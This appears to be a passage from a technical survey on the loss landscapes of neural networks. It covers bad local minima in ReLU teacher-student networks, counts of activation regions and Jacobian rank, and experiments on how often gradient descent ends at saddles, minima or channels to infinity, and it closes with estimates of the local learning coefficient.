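The threshold of 8 agrees with Safran and Shamir's example with eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons. Seven student neurons roughly copy seven teacher neurons, and the other two point away from the eighth teacher neuron. These two point in different directions, so splitting a single neuron could not have produced this arrangement.

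### Equations for the overlaps

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) uses inner products instead of weights as the unknowns. The loss depends only on the lengths of the neurons and the angles between them, so the overlaps w_i·w_j and w_i·v_j determine it. Under gradient flow, these overlaps follow a closed set of equations. Setting their rates of change to zero gives conditions that every critical point satisfies.

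The converse also holds wherever the loss is differentiable. If the overlaps stay constant under gradient flow, so does the loss, and the loss stays constant only where the gradient is zero. With 17 neurons in each network, there are 442 unknown overlaps, regardless of the input dimension.

This part is exact. To solve the equations, Huang and colleagues assume that the overlaps have a block pattern. In this pattern, j student neurons are anti-aligned, meaning that each has a negative overlap with its own teacher neuron, and the others are aligned. Neurons in the same group have the same overlaps. For k = m, this leaves 11 unknowns, which they find with Newton's method.

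They took the block pattern from simulations. After matching each student neuron to a teacher neuron, they saw two clusters in the final squared lengths of the student's neurons. With 17 teacher neurons and 17 or 18 student neurons, the losses they predict for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on coincide with the peaks in the distribution of final losses. With random teachers in 196 to 784 dimensions, the peaks are broader but stay in the same places.

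A solution with the block pattern is a critical point of the full loss, up to numerical error, by the symmetry argument above. But assuming this pattern does not guarantee that every bad minimum has it, or that a given solution is a minimum. Huang and colleagues tested stability by adding small random noise to the weights and rerunning descent, 20 times per noise level. This is weaker evidence than a certified lower bound on the Hessian.

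Two of their conclusions are hard to reconcile with the earlier results. They suggest that the minima become unstable once too many neurons are anti-aligned, but every neuron is anti-aligned in Arjevani and Field's fully symmetric family, whose points are minima for k = m. They also found no stable solution with a single anti-aligned neuron when k = m + 1, and conclude that one extra neuron removes such solutions. However, in the certified minimum with eight teacher and nine student neurons, the student fails to copy only one teacher neuron. Two student neurons are anti-aligned with that teacher neuron, so the disagreement may be partly about how anti-aligned neurons are counted.

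### A bad minimum at every width

Zimmermann and colleagues proved in October 2026 that adding enough neurons to the student does not always remove the bad minima, a question the examples above leave open. Their teacher has two inputs and three neurons of length 1, at angles 0°, 150° and 240°. For this teacher, the loss has a bad minimum whenever the student has three or more neurons.

At width three, the student neurons have the following lengths and directions. The values of r″ come from the formula for the sum of curvatures, since the plane has only one perpendicular direction.

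| Student neuron | Length | Direction | Opposite of nearest teacher line | r″ | If we split the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 320° | 330° | −0.05 | saddle |
| 2 | 1.391 | 190° | 180° | −0.10 | saddle |
| 3 | 0.604 | 65° | 60° | 0.03 | local minimum |

Each student neuron points in almost exactly the opposite direction to one of the teacher's neurons. The loss is about 0.0042, compared with 0.97 for a network that outputs zero.

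The certificate follows Safran and Shamir's approach with three changes. First, it bounds the Hessian from below throughout a small box instead of only at the centre, so it does not need third derivatives. For 2π times the loss, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is at least 1/16 throughout the box, which extends 1/50,000 from the centre in each coordinate, and the gradient at the centre is below 10⁻⁹. The loss is therefore strictly convex in the box and has exactly one minimum there.

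Second, all the bounds use exact fractions, and the proof checker Lean verifies them. Third, the proof that the loss is positive does not use numerical values. On the input line x = (ξ, 1), the teacher neuron at angle 0 has a kink at ξ = 0. No other neuron in either network has a kink there, so the two networks compute different functions.

Splitting the third neuron into as many copies as needed extends the minimum to larger widths. If the copies move slightly apart, replacing them with one neuron at their length-weighted average angle cannot raise the loss, because r is convex near that angle. This replacement gives a three-neuron network close to the original minimum, so its loss, and therefore the loss with the separated copies, is at least as high as the minimum's.

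At width three the minimum is strict, meaning every other nearby setting has a higher loss. At larger widths it is flat, because lengthening one copy and shortening another can leave the function unchanged.

These statements use mass (outgoing weight times length) and direction as coordinates. The masses are positive at the minimum, but nearby networks may have masses of either sign. Training the outgoing weights would therefore not remove the minimum.

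### Adding a linear skip connection

A linear skip connection adds a term b·x to the network's output, where b is a trainable vector. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that it removes bad minima under the following conditions:

- the teacher's outgoing weights are positive, and its neurons' directions lie in a single plane, which may be part of a higher-dimensional input space;
- the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher;
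- the student's outgoing weights are nonnegative at the minimum.

Every local minimum that meets these conditions has zero loss. The teacher may have a skip connection of its own.

The proof again uses the identity max(0, z) = ½z + ½|z|. For Gaussian inputs, the even functions ½|w·x| are uncorrelated with linear functions, so the loss equals the loss of a network with activation ½|z| plus half the squared distance between b and the best skip vector. Training b reduces the second term to zero. In the first term, neurons with weights w and −w compute the same function, so a reversed neuron causes no error for the others to compensate for.

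Only the lines along which the neurons point now matter. The proof first shows that at a local minimum with nonnegative outgoing weights, every active student neuron lies in the span of the teacher's neurons. This holds in any dimension of two or more, with or without a skip connection, and reduces the problem to the plane. A local minimum with an unused neuron would fit the teacher exactly, so every neuron is active at a bad minimum.

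At a bad minimum, the analogue of r for the activation ½|z| would have a negative second derivative at every student neuron. Two student neurons on the same line could then turn apart and lower the loss, so all the student's lines must be different. Every gap between neighbouring student lines must also contain a teacher line. A student with more neurons than the teacher would have more gaps between its lines than there are teacher lines, so it has no bad minima.

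If the widths are equal, student and teacher lines alternate around the circle. For this case, the proof gives an explicit direction of negative curvature, which language models helped find. Showing that the curvature is negative takes a long trigonometric calculation, which Lean has checked. Zimmermann and colleagues tried repeatedly to turn the calculation into a readable proof but were not satisfied with the results.

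They conjecture that the result holds even when the teacher's directions do not lie in a plane, in which case it would also cover the orthogonal teachers with six or more neurons. The proof depends on the order of lines around a circle and does not extend to higher dimensions. It also covers only one hidden layer.

The result carries over only partly to finite data. For any chosen radius, if the inputs approximate a Gaussian distribution well enough, a student fits all the data whenever no weights within that radius of its own give a lower loss. The required accuracy depends on the radius, so the theorem does not rule out bad minima that are lowest only within a smaller radius.

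### How many directions a wide student uses

For networks with two inputs and no skip connection, Zimmermann and colleagues also show that the student's neurons point in at most 2m different directions at any critical point where all the student's masses are positive. This bound holds for any student width, and the teacher's outgoing weights can have either sign.

The proof counts the intervals of angles on which r + r″ is positive. This sum consists of pieces of sine waves joined at the angles of the neurons and their opposites. At a critical point, each student direction must lie on a teacher line, or one of these intervals must end between it and the next student direction. Each interval contains a teacher direction or its opposite, and there are at most 2m such directions.

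The limit is exact for odd m ≥ 3. An example is a teacher whose neurons are at the corners of a regular m-sided polygon, each with mass 2. A student with mass 1 at each corner and at each opposite point fits this teacher exactly with 2m directions, because 2max(0, z) = max(0, z) + max(0, −z) + z and the corners add up to zero.

If k > 2m, at least two neurons must therefore share a direction, and mass can move between them without changing the function or the conditions for a critical point. So for networks with two inputs, no critical point with all masses positive is isolated when k > 2m, even if the outgoing weights are fixed.

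### Why descent found no bad minima in wider students

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of widths up to 20 and found no bad minima when the student had at least two more neurons than the teacher. They hoped it could be proved that a sufficiently wide student has none. The three-neuron teacher shows that no such theorem holds for all teachers, but it does not contradict their runs, which used only orthogonal teachers.

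The angles between the teacher's neurons affect the sign of r″. At the six-neuron minimum of an orthogonal teacher, splitting any neuron produces a saddle. Zimmermann and colleagues' teacher has two angles greater than 90°. At its bad minimum, one student neuron has positive r″, so splitting that neuron preserves the minimum.

Even with the teacher for which these minima exist, descent from a random start may rarely reach them when the student is wide. In a student with 100 neurons, the construction puts one neuron in the first direction, one in the second and the other 98 in the third. A second neuron in either of the first two directions would turn the point into a saddle. The theorem proves that these minima exist but does not estimate how many starting points lead to them.

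The runs could also have missed rare minima of orthogonal teachers. Huang and colleagues used ten times as many starts and still found a few bad minima with 17 teacher neurons and 19 student neurons. None of these results determines whether an orthogonal teacher has no bad minima once the student is wide enough.

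## Counting activation regions: how common bad minima are in wide ReLU networks

ReLU networks have bad local minima for almost every large data set, and some teacher networks produce them at every student width. Neither result measures how much of parameter space these minima occupy. A finite data set divides parameter space into finitely many activation regions, so we can measure how common bad minima are by the fraction of regions that contain one. With enough hidden neurons this fraction is often tiny, because in most regions any critical point fits the data exactly.

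### Why full rank forces an exact fit

Take a network with p parameters and one output, trained on n examples with the square loss ½‖e‖², where e is the vector of the n errors. The Jacobian J is the n × p matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀe. If J has rank n, the columns of Jᵀ are linearly independent, so Jᵀe = 0 implies e = 0.

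Every differentiable critical point with a full-rank Jacobian is therefore a global minimum with zero loss. The argument rules out saddles as well as bad minima, and it applies to any model with at least as many parameters as examples. The converse fails, since there may be no bad minima even where the rank is lower.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the derivative of the output on example x_j with respect to w_i is a_i x_j if neuron i is on for that example, and zero otherwise. If no outgoing weight is zero, the rank of this part of J depends only on the inputs and on which neurons are on for which examples, so it is the same throughout an activation region.

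The earlier one-neuron example with targets 1 and −1 shows why zero outgoing weights need care. Where the neuron is on for both training examples, J has rank 2 unless the outgoing weight a is 0, and the only critical points are the saddles with a = 0.

*Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks* (Soudry and Hoffer, 2017) shows that at a differentiable local minimum, the sum of e_j x_j over the examples that activate each neuron is zero, including for neurons with a_i = 0. If the sum were not zero for a neuron with a_i = 0, that neuron would be an escape neuron, and the point would be a saddle.

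### Earlier results for very wide layers

Older theorems reached full rank by making one layer about as wide as the data set is large. In Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, some hidden layer has at least n − 1 neurons. A critical point is then a global minimum under two conditions:

- every weight matrix beyond the one that directly follows the wide layer has full column rank, so the layers above cannot widen again;
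- the Hessian is nonsingular when restricted to the parameters of some set of layers above the wide one, which must include the next layer.

The theorem covers deep networks with increasing analytic activations such as sigmoid, tanh and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), but not ReLU itself.

For almost all weights, the wide layer's outputs on the n examples, together with a constant for the bias, have rank n. At a critical point with this property, the error signal must vanish at the next layer, and the rank condition then implies that it also vanishes at the output. A critical point may instead lie in the exceptional set where the rank is lower. In that case, the Hessian condition allows one to use the implicit function theorem to change the lower layers slightly and adjust the upper ones so that their gradient stays zero. Nearby points then have full rank and minimal loss, so by continuity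 the original point also has minimal loss.

The Hessian condition limits the theorem to networks whose wide layer has exactly n − 1 neurons. If the layer has n or more, the next layer's weights and biases have flat directions like those Cooper found in wide networks, so the restricted Hessian is always singular.

The theorem does not exclude bad local minima that violate one of its conditions. Nguyen and Hein conjectured that bad minima with low-rank weight matrices do not exist, but they left open whether degenerate ones do. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) shows that, for typical inputs whose dimension is small compared with √n, some targets give networks with smooth activations a bad minimum at any width. With one-dimensional inputs, one hidden sigmoid layer and at least five examples, these targets form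 a set of positive volume. These results contradict a 1995 theorem by Yu and Chen for one hidden layer, which Nguyen and Hein had set out to generalize.

### Counting on–off patterns

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) requires far fewer neurons because it allows some regions to be bad. The network has d inputs, k hidden neurons and no biases. A k × n table of zeros and ones describes each region by recording which neurons are on for each of the n examples. If k is at least n/d and at least a constant times log(n/ε), then for almost all data, at most a fraction ε of these tables fail to give full rank. The first condition means that the hidden layer has at least as many incoming weights as there are examples. With 60,000 examples and 784 inputs, it requires at least 77 neurons.

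The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the examples into at most d groups of at most k each.
2. Fill in the table at random. A random k × k matrix of zeros and ones is singular with probability of about 0.71^k or less, so with high probability the columns within every group are linearly independent.
3. Choose special inputs, giving every example in group s the s-th coordinate vector. J then splits into one block per group and has rank n.
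4. Full rank means that some n × n determinant is nonzero. This determinant is a polynomial in the inputs. Since it is nonzero for the special inputs, it is nonzero for almost all inputs.

Karhadkar and colleagues state the second condition with log(n/(εd)) instead of log(n/ε), which would allow a constant width when d grows in proportion to n. That condition is too weak. Suppose 10,000 examples have linearly independent inputs and positive targets, and the network has ten neurons. With probability above 99.99%, a random table leaves some example with no active neuron. The region then contains a bad minimum that fits all the other examples exactly and outputs zero on the inactive example. If the condition uses log(n/ε), step 2 holds for every group at once.

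A more serious limitation is that most tables may describe no weights at all. For inputs in general position, one neuron can produce only

2(C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + ... + C(n−1, d−1))

of the 2^n conceivable patterns, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. With two inputs and ten examples this is 20 out of 1,024. For a network with five neurons, only about three tables in a billion correspond to a region that exists. A theorem that allows 1% of the tables to be exceptions then gives no information about the actual regions.

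If d is at least n and the inputs are linearly independent, every table corresponds to a region. The rank condition then requires only that each example activate at least one neuron, and at most a fraction n/2^k of the regions violate it. However, a linear function fits such data exactly, so the bad minima that start from an imperfect affine fit do not arise. Karhadkar and colleagues leave open how many regions exist when d is between 1 and n.

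### One input

With a single input and hidden biases, all the regions can be listed. A neuron is on for all the examples to one side of its kink, which allows 2n patterns per neuron and (2n)^k regions. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that if

k ≥ 2n log(n/ε),

then at most a fraction ε of these regions lack full rank. J has full rank if at least one neuron is on for every example and every gap between neighbouring inputs contains a kink. Choosing a region at random is like collecting coupons, where each neuron supplies one coupon and the network needs a complete set. For 100 examples and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1,843 neurons.

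The network thus needs more neurons than examples, and the logarithm is not just an artefact of the proof. If two neighbouring gaps contain no kink, every neuron is affine or zero across the three examples around them. The outputs on these examples then satisfy a fixed linear relation, so J cannot have full rank. Randomly placed kinks leave no such pair of gaps only when k is roughly ½n log n or more.

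A region without bad minima may also lack good ones, because it may have no critical points. For one-dimensional inputs, Karhadkar and colleagues show that most regions do contain exact fits if at least 2n log(2n/ε) neurons have positive outgoing weights and as many have negative ones. The fit is built from left to right. In each gap between examples, a neuron switches on and corrects the output at the next example without changing it at earlier ones. Both signs are needed because the correction may have to go up or down. With k neurons and fixed outgoing weights, the exact fits in such a region form a flat set of dimension 2k − n. For 100 examples and ε = 0.01, the condition requires 3,962 neurons and the set has 7,824 dimensions, so none of these minima is isolated.

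### Deep networks and a rank experiment

For deeper networks, Karhadkar and colleagues apply the argument to the last hidden layer, which needs slightly more than n neurons. The earlier hidden layers need only logarithmically many neurons in n, enough to give different examples different on–off patterns. Most tables then give full rank, but the count again includes tables that no weights can produce.

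They also measured the rank of J in networks with one hidden layer. For each combination of width, input dimension d and number of examples n, they drew Gaussian inputs and random weights 100 times and recorded how often J had full rank. This frequency rises from near 0 to near 1 as the width increases. The width at which this happens grows linearly with n, and more slowly for larger d, as the n/d condition predicts. When d grows in proportion to n, the required width looks constant, although a logarithmic increase would be hard to see in the plot.

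In a second experiment, they searched randomly chosen regions for exact fits by solving a quadratic program in each. With one input, the transition occurred at a width close to the predicted n log n. Targets on a parabola needed fewer neurons than random targets. With two and five inputs, most regions contained an exact fit once the network was wide enough, which the theory does not yet explain.

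### Regions by volume

A count treats all activation regions equally, whatever their size, but randomly initialized weights are not equally likely to land in each one. The relevant measure is therefore the probability that they land in a given region.

Soudry and Hoffer used this measure for leaky ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs. They compared the regions that contain exact fits with the regions that contain differentiable minima misclassifying at least a fixed fraction of the examples. As n grows, the regions with these bad minima become exponentially smaller in total than those with exact fits, provided that d grows faster than √n and k grows faster than (n/d) log⁴ n. The factor log⁴ n exceeds 10,000 for 50,000 examples, so the result applies more to the limit of large n than to real data sets.

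Karhadkar and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption but need the inputs to be well separated. They measure separation by a number γ: for every nonzero vector u, a random neuron's on–off pattern must have a nonzero inner product with u with probability at least γ. Random Gaussian weights then give full rank with probability at least 1 − ε if

k ≥ (8/γ²) log(d/ε) + (2/γ)(n/d + 1).

For orthogonal inputs, γ is ½ and the bound is modest. If the inputs are two-dimensional, at least two of the n examples are within an angle of 360°/n of each other. A random neuron separates these two with probability at most 2/n, so γ is at most 2/n and the bound grows at least as fast as n².

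### Weight decay requires many more neurons

Weight decay makes good regions much rarer. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) count the non-empty regions of a network with one hidden layer, counting regions separately when the signs of the outgoing weights differ. If the width is at least a constant times min(n^d, 2^n) log(n/ε), all but a fraction ε of the regions contain a global minimum and no spurious minimum.

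The proof starts from the convex reformulation, which gives a global minimum with at most n + 1 active neurons. Any region whose neurons include the patterns and signs of these active neurons also contains a global minimum and has no bad minima. A random region is likely to include them all once the width is well above the number of possible combinations of pattern and sign.

| Inputs d | Examples n | n/d | Combinations of pattern and sign per neuron |
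|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 20,144 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | about 7.7 trillion |

Without weight decay, any exact fit is a global minimum, and wide networks have many exact fits. Weight decay favors those with small weights, which are possible only with particular activation patterns.

Boursier and colleagues use orthogonal inputs to show that the large width is sometimes necessary. If weight decay is not too strong, a region contains a global minimum only if one neuron with a positive outgoing weight is on for every example with a positive target, and another with a negative outgoing weight is on for every example with a negative target. With 20 examples of each kind and 1,000 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the regions meet this condition. Without weight decay, only about 0.004% of the regions have bad minima, even with just 20 neurons.

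For orthogonal inputs, gradient flow never changes which examples a neuron is active on, so the count also limits how often training can succeed. In this example, gradient flow from randomly oriented neurons has a less than 0.1% probability of reaching a global minimum, whatever the scale of the initialization.

Boursier and colleagues tested 100 random regions per setting on each of five Gaussian data sets labelled by a teacher with ten neurons. Few regions contained a global minimum until the width passed the number of combinations, and then nearly all did. Below that width, the share of regions with a spurious minimum was usually small but reached about 10%, so most regions contained neither kind of minimum. The test accepts Clarke stationary points, so some of the spurious minima counted here may be saddles. With orthogonal inputs, by contrast, almost every region contained either a global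 or a spurious minimum.

### Most regions are not most minima

These counts are compatible with the proofs that bad minima exist for almost all data, because such a proof needs only one bad region. With one-dimensional input, ten examples and 139 neurons, there are about 10^181 regions, and at most 1% of them lack full rank. The minimum constructed from the best affine fit lies in one of those, the region where every neuron is active on every example.

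Although almost all regions contain no bad minima, a single region can make almost all local minima bad by volume. This happens in the one-input networks that Karhadkar and colleagues study, which have no output bias, unless all the targets are zero. In the region where every neuron is off for every example, the loss is flat and every point is a bad minimum. This region has positive volume, while the exact fits have zero volume because they must satisfy n equations.

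Kamber and Parhi make the same distinction for weight decay, noting that Boursier and colleagues' theorem does not imply that almost all local minima are global. Training from small weights also does not choose a region at random. In the earlier example where all active neurons end up pointing in one direction, Boursier and colleagues prove that gradient flow misses the global minimum with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^k, a lower bound that rises with width. In wide networks, the limit of gradient flow is usually a saddle, because some neurons have shrunk to zero and could be used to reduce the penalty.

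The general theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues and that of Soudry and Hoffer do not cover minima on the boundaries between regions, so a region counted as good may still have a bad minimum on its edge. The weight-decay theorem does cover the boundaries, as does a second theorem for one-dimensional inputs. The second theorem uses only the outgoing weights, because the loss is smooth in these even at a kink. Suppose that for each example some neuron is off to the left of that example and on from there rightward. The outputs of these neurons then form a triangular matrix with a positive diagonal, so the derivatives with respect to the outgoing weights have rank n and every local minimum fits the data. The same width, 2n log(n/ε), is enough for this to hold in all but a fraction ε of the regions.

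## Training runs: which critical points gradient descent meets

Gradient descent reaches some activation regions more often than others, so the share of regions with bad minima does not determine how often training ends at a bad minimum. Training runs measure that frequency directly, but only for the data, starting weights and algorithm used. In some experiments training starts near a known saddle, while in others it starts from random weights and researchers try to identify the critical points it approaches.

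### Starting beside a saddle

Achour and colleagues found that Adam left strict saddles quickly but often lingered near non-strict ones. They trained a linear network with five layers, 10 inputs, 4 outputs and hidden layers of width 10. For each run, they drew 100 random inputs and independent random targets, then initialized the network near a critical point that uses the two leading eigenvectors of Σ. They started 10,000 runs near a strict saddle and 10,000 near a non-strict one.

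Both saddles have the same end-to-end matrix and loss, and differ only in the three middle layers. These layers are identity matrices at the strict saddle, so they pass every signal, while at the non-strict saddle they pass only the two directions already in use. Achour and colleagues added noise of about 10% of each layer's norm, and counted a run as escaped once its loss had fallen halfway to the critical value for three eigenvectors.

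The two saddles are extreme cases. The loss falls at second order near the strict one and only at fifth order near the non-strict one, where the idle parts of all five layers are zero. A strict saddle whose middle layers almost block the idle directions could also delay Adam for a long time.

The noise also differed between the two saddles. It was proportional to each layer's norm, so in the middle layers it was √5 ≈ 2.2 times larger at the strict saddle. With equal noise, the runs near the non-strict saddle would probably have escaped sooner. But plain gradient descent would probably have taken longer than Adam, which divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so its steps shrink less on a plateau. The experiment shows that the type of saddle can greatly affect escape times, but not how often training from ordinary starting weights comes near either type.

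### Descent towards the thalweg

Lejay and colleagues started from random weights instead and measured how close descent comes to the critical thalweg, the set of end-to-end matrices that contains all the critical ones. They trained a two-layer linear network with 300 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 250 outputs for 2,000 steps, repeated this 50 times for each of four input distributions, and averaged over the last 20 steps. (The stated sizes cannot all be right, because the targets are the inputs plus noise, which requires as many outputs as inputs.)

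On the thalweg, WᵀG = 0, where G is the gradient with respect to the end-to-end matrix W. Lejay and colleagues measure distance from the thalweg as half the norm of WᵀG, divided by the number of inputs times the number of outputs (300 × 250). This distance ended between 0.0007 and 0.0009. These values are small partly because of the division. Without it, they would be between 52 and 68.

The length of the predictions divided by the length of the targets also matched the cosine of the angle between them to two decimal places, as it should on the thalweg. However, the two agree for any W whose loss cannot be lowered by multiplying W by a constant, which is a much weaker condition than being on the thalweg.

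The loss was still falling when the runs stopped, and the gradient norms for the two layers were between about 20 and 50. Lejay and colleagues conclude that gradient descent bypasses the critical points that are not minima. The runs are consistent with this, but they had not converged to a minimum, so descent could still have slowed near a saddle later.

### Two saddles and a minimum at a kink

Wu and colleagues followed the training of a small ReLU network for much longer. They used 50 hidden neurons and five training examples with inputs (x, 1), where the constant 1 acts as a bias.

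| x | −1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.28 | −0.1 | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.22 |

The run started with all weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 5 × 10⁻⁶ and lasted 500,000 steps of gradient descent with step size 0.001. The loss had three plateaus. Gradient descent left the first at about step 42,000 and the second at about step 152,000, then stayed on the third for the rest of the run.

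While the weights were still tiny, most of the neurons that were on for at least one example turned towards a few shared directions. One group settled at an angle of 2.53 radians, perpendicular to the input (0.7, 1), so these neurons sit on a kink. Neurons between 3.93 and 5.67 radians are off for all five examples and never move. A random direction falls in this range with probability 28%, so on average about 14 of the 50 neurons start there.

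Wu and colleagues tested whether the last plateau is near a minimum by looking for escape neurons, whose weights can be changed to lower the loss at a saddle. With one output, an escape neuron has outgoing weight a_i = 0. Gradient flow keeps ‖w_i‖² − a_i² constant, where w_i is the neuron's incoming weight vector, so when all the weights start tiny, ‖w_i‖ stays close to |a_i|. Near a saddle, some neuron must therefore have tiny weights and be active for at least one example. Wu and colleagues found such neurons on the first two plateaus but none on the third, so any stationary point near the third must be a local minimum.

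They also perturbed the final weights 5,000 times, and the loss rose every time. This test is weaker than the escape-neuron test because random perturbations of the network's 150 weights could easily miss a way down. If a saddle has curvature 10 in one direction and −0.1 in another, only about 6% of the directions in that plane lower the loss, and each further direction of positive curvature makes the share smaller. The perturbations were also too small to cross any kink, while the escape-neuron test covers both sides.

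Whether training ends badly depends on the scale of the starting weights. When Wu and colleagues made the weights 175 times larger without changing their directions, the neurons formed four groups instead of two and the network fitted all five examples. Rescaling does not switch any neuron on or off, so both runs began in the same activation region. So even a complete list of the good and bad regions would not be enough to predict where this network ends up.

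### How often descent ends in a bad minimum

Safran and Shamir measured how common such endings are with 1,000 runs for each pair of teacher and student widths. Each run used step size 0.1 and stopped when the gradient norm for every neuron was at most 10⁻⁹. They applied their computer-assisted proof to the runs that ended with a loss above 0.01. No run ended with a loss between 0.001 and 0.01, and they treated lower losses as close to the global minimum. The table gives the share of runs that ended near a certified bad minimum.

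| Teacher neurons | Same width | One extra student neuron | Two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none found |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | none found |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |

An extra neuron helps at every width, but its benefit shrinks as the teacher grows. Certification failed for at most 2.4% of the runs for any pair of widths. Every certified minimum was within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the point where descent stopped, so it is clear what kind of critical point descent had approached in these runs.

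The "none found" entries are less conclusive. If 0.3% of runs ended at a bad minimum, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of 1,000 runs did. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 starts for a teacher with 17 neurons, which gave them more information about rare minima. The final losses cluster at discrete levels, one for each number of anti-aligned student neurons.

| Anti-aligned neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
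|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| remainder | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

The last row is the difference from 100% and may include runs with five or more anti-aligned neurons.

At equal width, the two experiments agree fairly well, with 13% of Huang and colleagues' runs and 10% of Safran and Shamir's reaching the global minimum. With one extra neuron, the figures are 59% and about 77%. This larger gap may come from different starting weights or stopping rules. With two extra neurons, Huang and colleagues found bad minima in 0.36% of runs. At that rate, 1,000 runs would find none only about 3% of the time, so the experiments may differ there too.

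Huang and colleagues' own figures are also inconsistent with each other. In a separate comparison of training methods, they report that ordinary gradient descent with 19 student neurons reached the global minimum in 77.50% of runs, not 99.63%. If more than a fifth of runs had ended in bad minima, Safran and Shamir would almost certainly have seen some, so the higher figure is more plausible.

In the same comparison, 13.24% of the equal-width runs that also trained the outgoing weights reached the global minimum, almost the same share as with fixed outgoing weights. Letting these weights vary turns isolated minima into continuous families, but in these runs it did not make the minima easier to avoid.

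All these rates are for orthogonal teachers and one initialization scheme. The runs can also miss minima that few starting points lead to.

### A small gradient with no critical point nearby

When Huang and colleagues held the length of each student neuron fixed, many runs with 19 neurons had not settled after 12 million steps. Because the gradients were small, they suspected that these runs were near saddles. But a small gradient alone does not show that a critical point is near. Close to a nondegenerate critical point, the distance to it is roughly at most the gradient norm divided by the smallest absolute Hessian eigenvalue. This bound is not useful if that eigenvalue can be arbitrarily close to zero.

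The gradient can become very small even when the loss has no critical point. For example, the function 1/A², for A > 0, has slope −2/A³, which is never zero. At A = 1,300 the slope is below 10⁻⁹ in size, small enough to meet Safran and Shamir's stopping rule, but the point would still fail their certificate test. A sphere on which the loss is provably higher than at its centre exists only if 3λ² > 8Bε, where ε is the gradient norm, λ is the smallest Hessian eigenvalue and B is a bound on the third derivative. For 1/A², 3λ² is 108/A⁸ and 8Bε is at least 384/A⁸, so the test fails for every A.

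Martinelli and colleagues found that ordinary training often leads to this situation. Two neurons develop nearly equal incoming weights w + εΔ and w − εΔ, while their outgoing weights grow in opposite directions like a/(2ε) and −a/(2ε). For a smooth activation σ, their joint output approaches

a (Δ·x) σ′(w·x),

which is a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate σ′(w·x). The loss approaches its limiting value with an error proportional to ε², or to 1/A² if A is the size of the outgoing weights. The slope along this channel therefore falls like 1/A³, as in the example, and the minimum exists only at infinity.

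The experiments used 4,420 networks trained from random starts, with softplus or erf activations and up to three hidden layers. A run counted as being in a channel if the norm of its weights exceeded 1,000, two neurons had almost parallel incoming weights, and more than 90% of each update stayed within the weights of the neurons involved. Channels appeared on every data set and were more common when the target function was rougher. The channels had losses similar to those of ordinary minima, and without careful inspection they look like flat minima with finite weights.

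For ReLU networks on finite data, gradient flow can get stuck at a kink instead. Martinelli and colleagues give an example of a ReLU channel with infinite data, where the target is x_2 when x_1 is positive and zero otherwise. Two neurons can approximate this target as closely as desired, but only with ever larger outgoing weights.

*Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) shows a related problem with algorithms designed to find critical points. Some of these algorithms try to minimize ½‖∇L‖², whose gradient is the Hessian times ∇L. This product is zero at critical points, but also wherever ∇L is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. For example, x³ + 0.001x has no critical points, but its slope reaches a minimum of 0.001 at x = 0. An algorithm that minimizes the squared slope stops there, and a tolerance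 of 0.01 would accept the point as critical. Frye and colleagues found that these algorithms often stop in or pass through such regions of deep network losses, so earlier statistics on the "critical points" of large networks should be interpreted with care.

### Estimating degeneracy in trained networks

Much recent work on large networks measures degeneracy instead of searching for exact critical points. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a local version of the real log canonical threshold λ. Its value is p/2 at a nondegenerate minimum with p parameters and lower at a degenerate one.

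The usual estimate samples weights near the trained weights θ_0, favouring low losses, and computes

nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at θ_0),

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low losses. If the volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows like ε^λ, and each setting has probability weight e^(−nβ × excess loss), the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ recovers λ. The standard sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise.

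In Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on deep linear networks, SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate global minima. It was accurate at less degenerate ones, which they tested only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight worked over a wider range of settings but overestimated λ at the less degenerate minima. All five samplers could give the right average at some step size, but many SGLD runs diverged at that step size.

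These errors can be large even in tiny models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) computed exact values of λ for two-parameter networks with polynomial activations and the same weights in every layer. SGLD underestimated λ in every case. With quadratic activations, the error grew from 9.7% with one layer to 75.2% with five, where the estimate was about a quarter of the true value and made the minimum look much more degenerate than it is. The experiment used one fixed set of sampler settings, so tuning might reduce the error.

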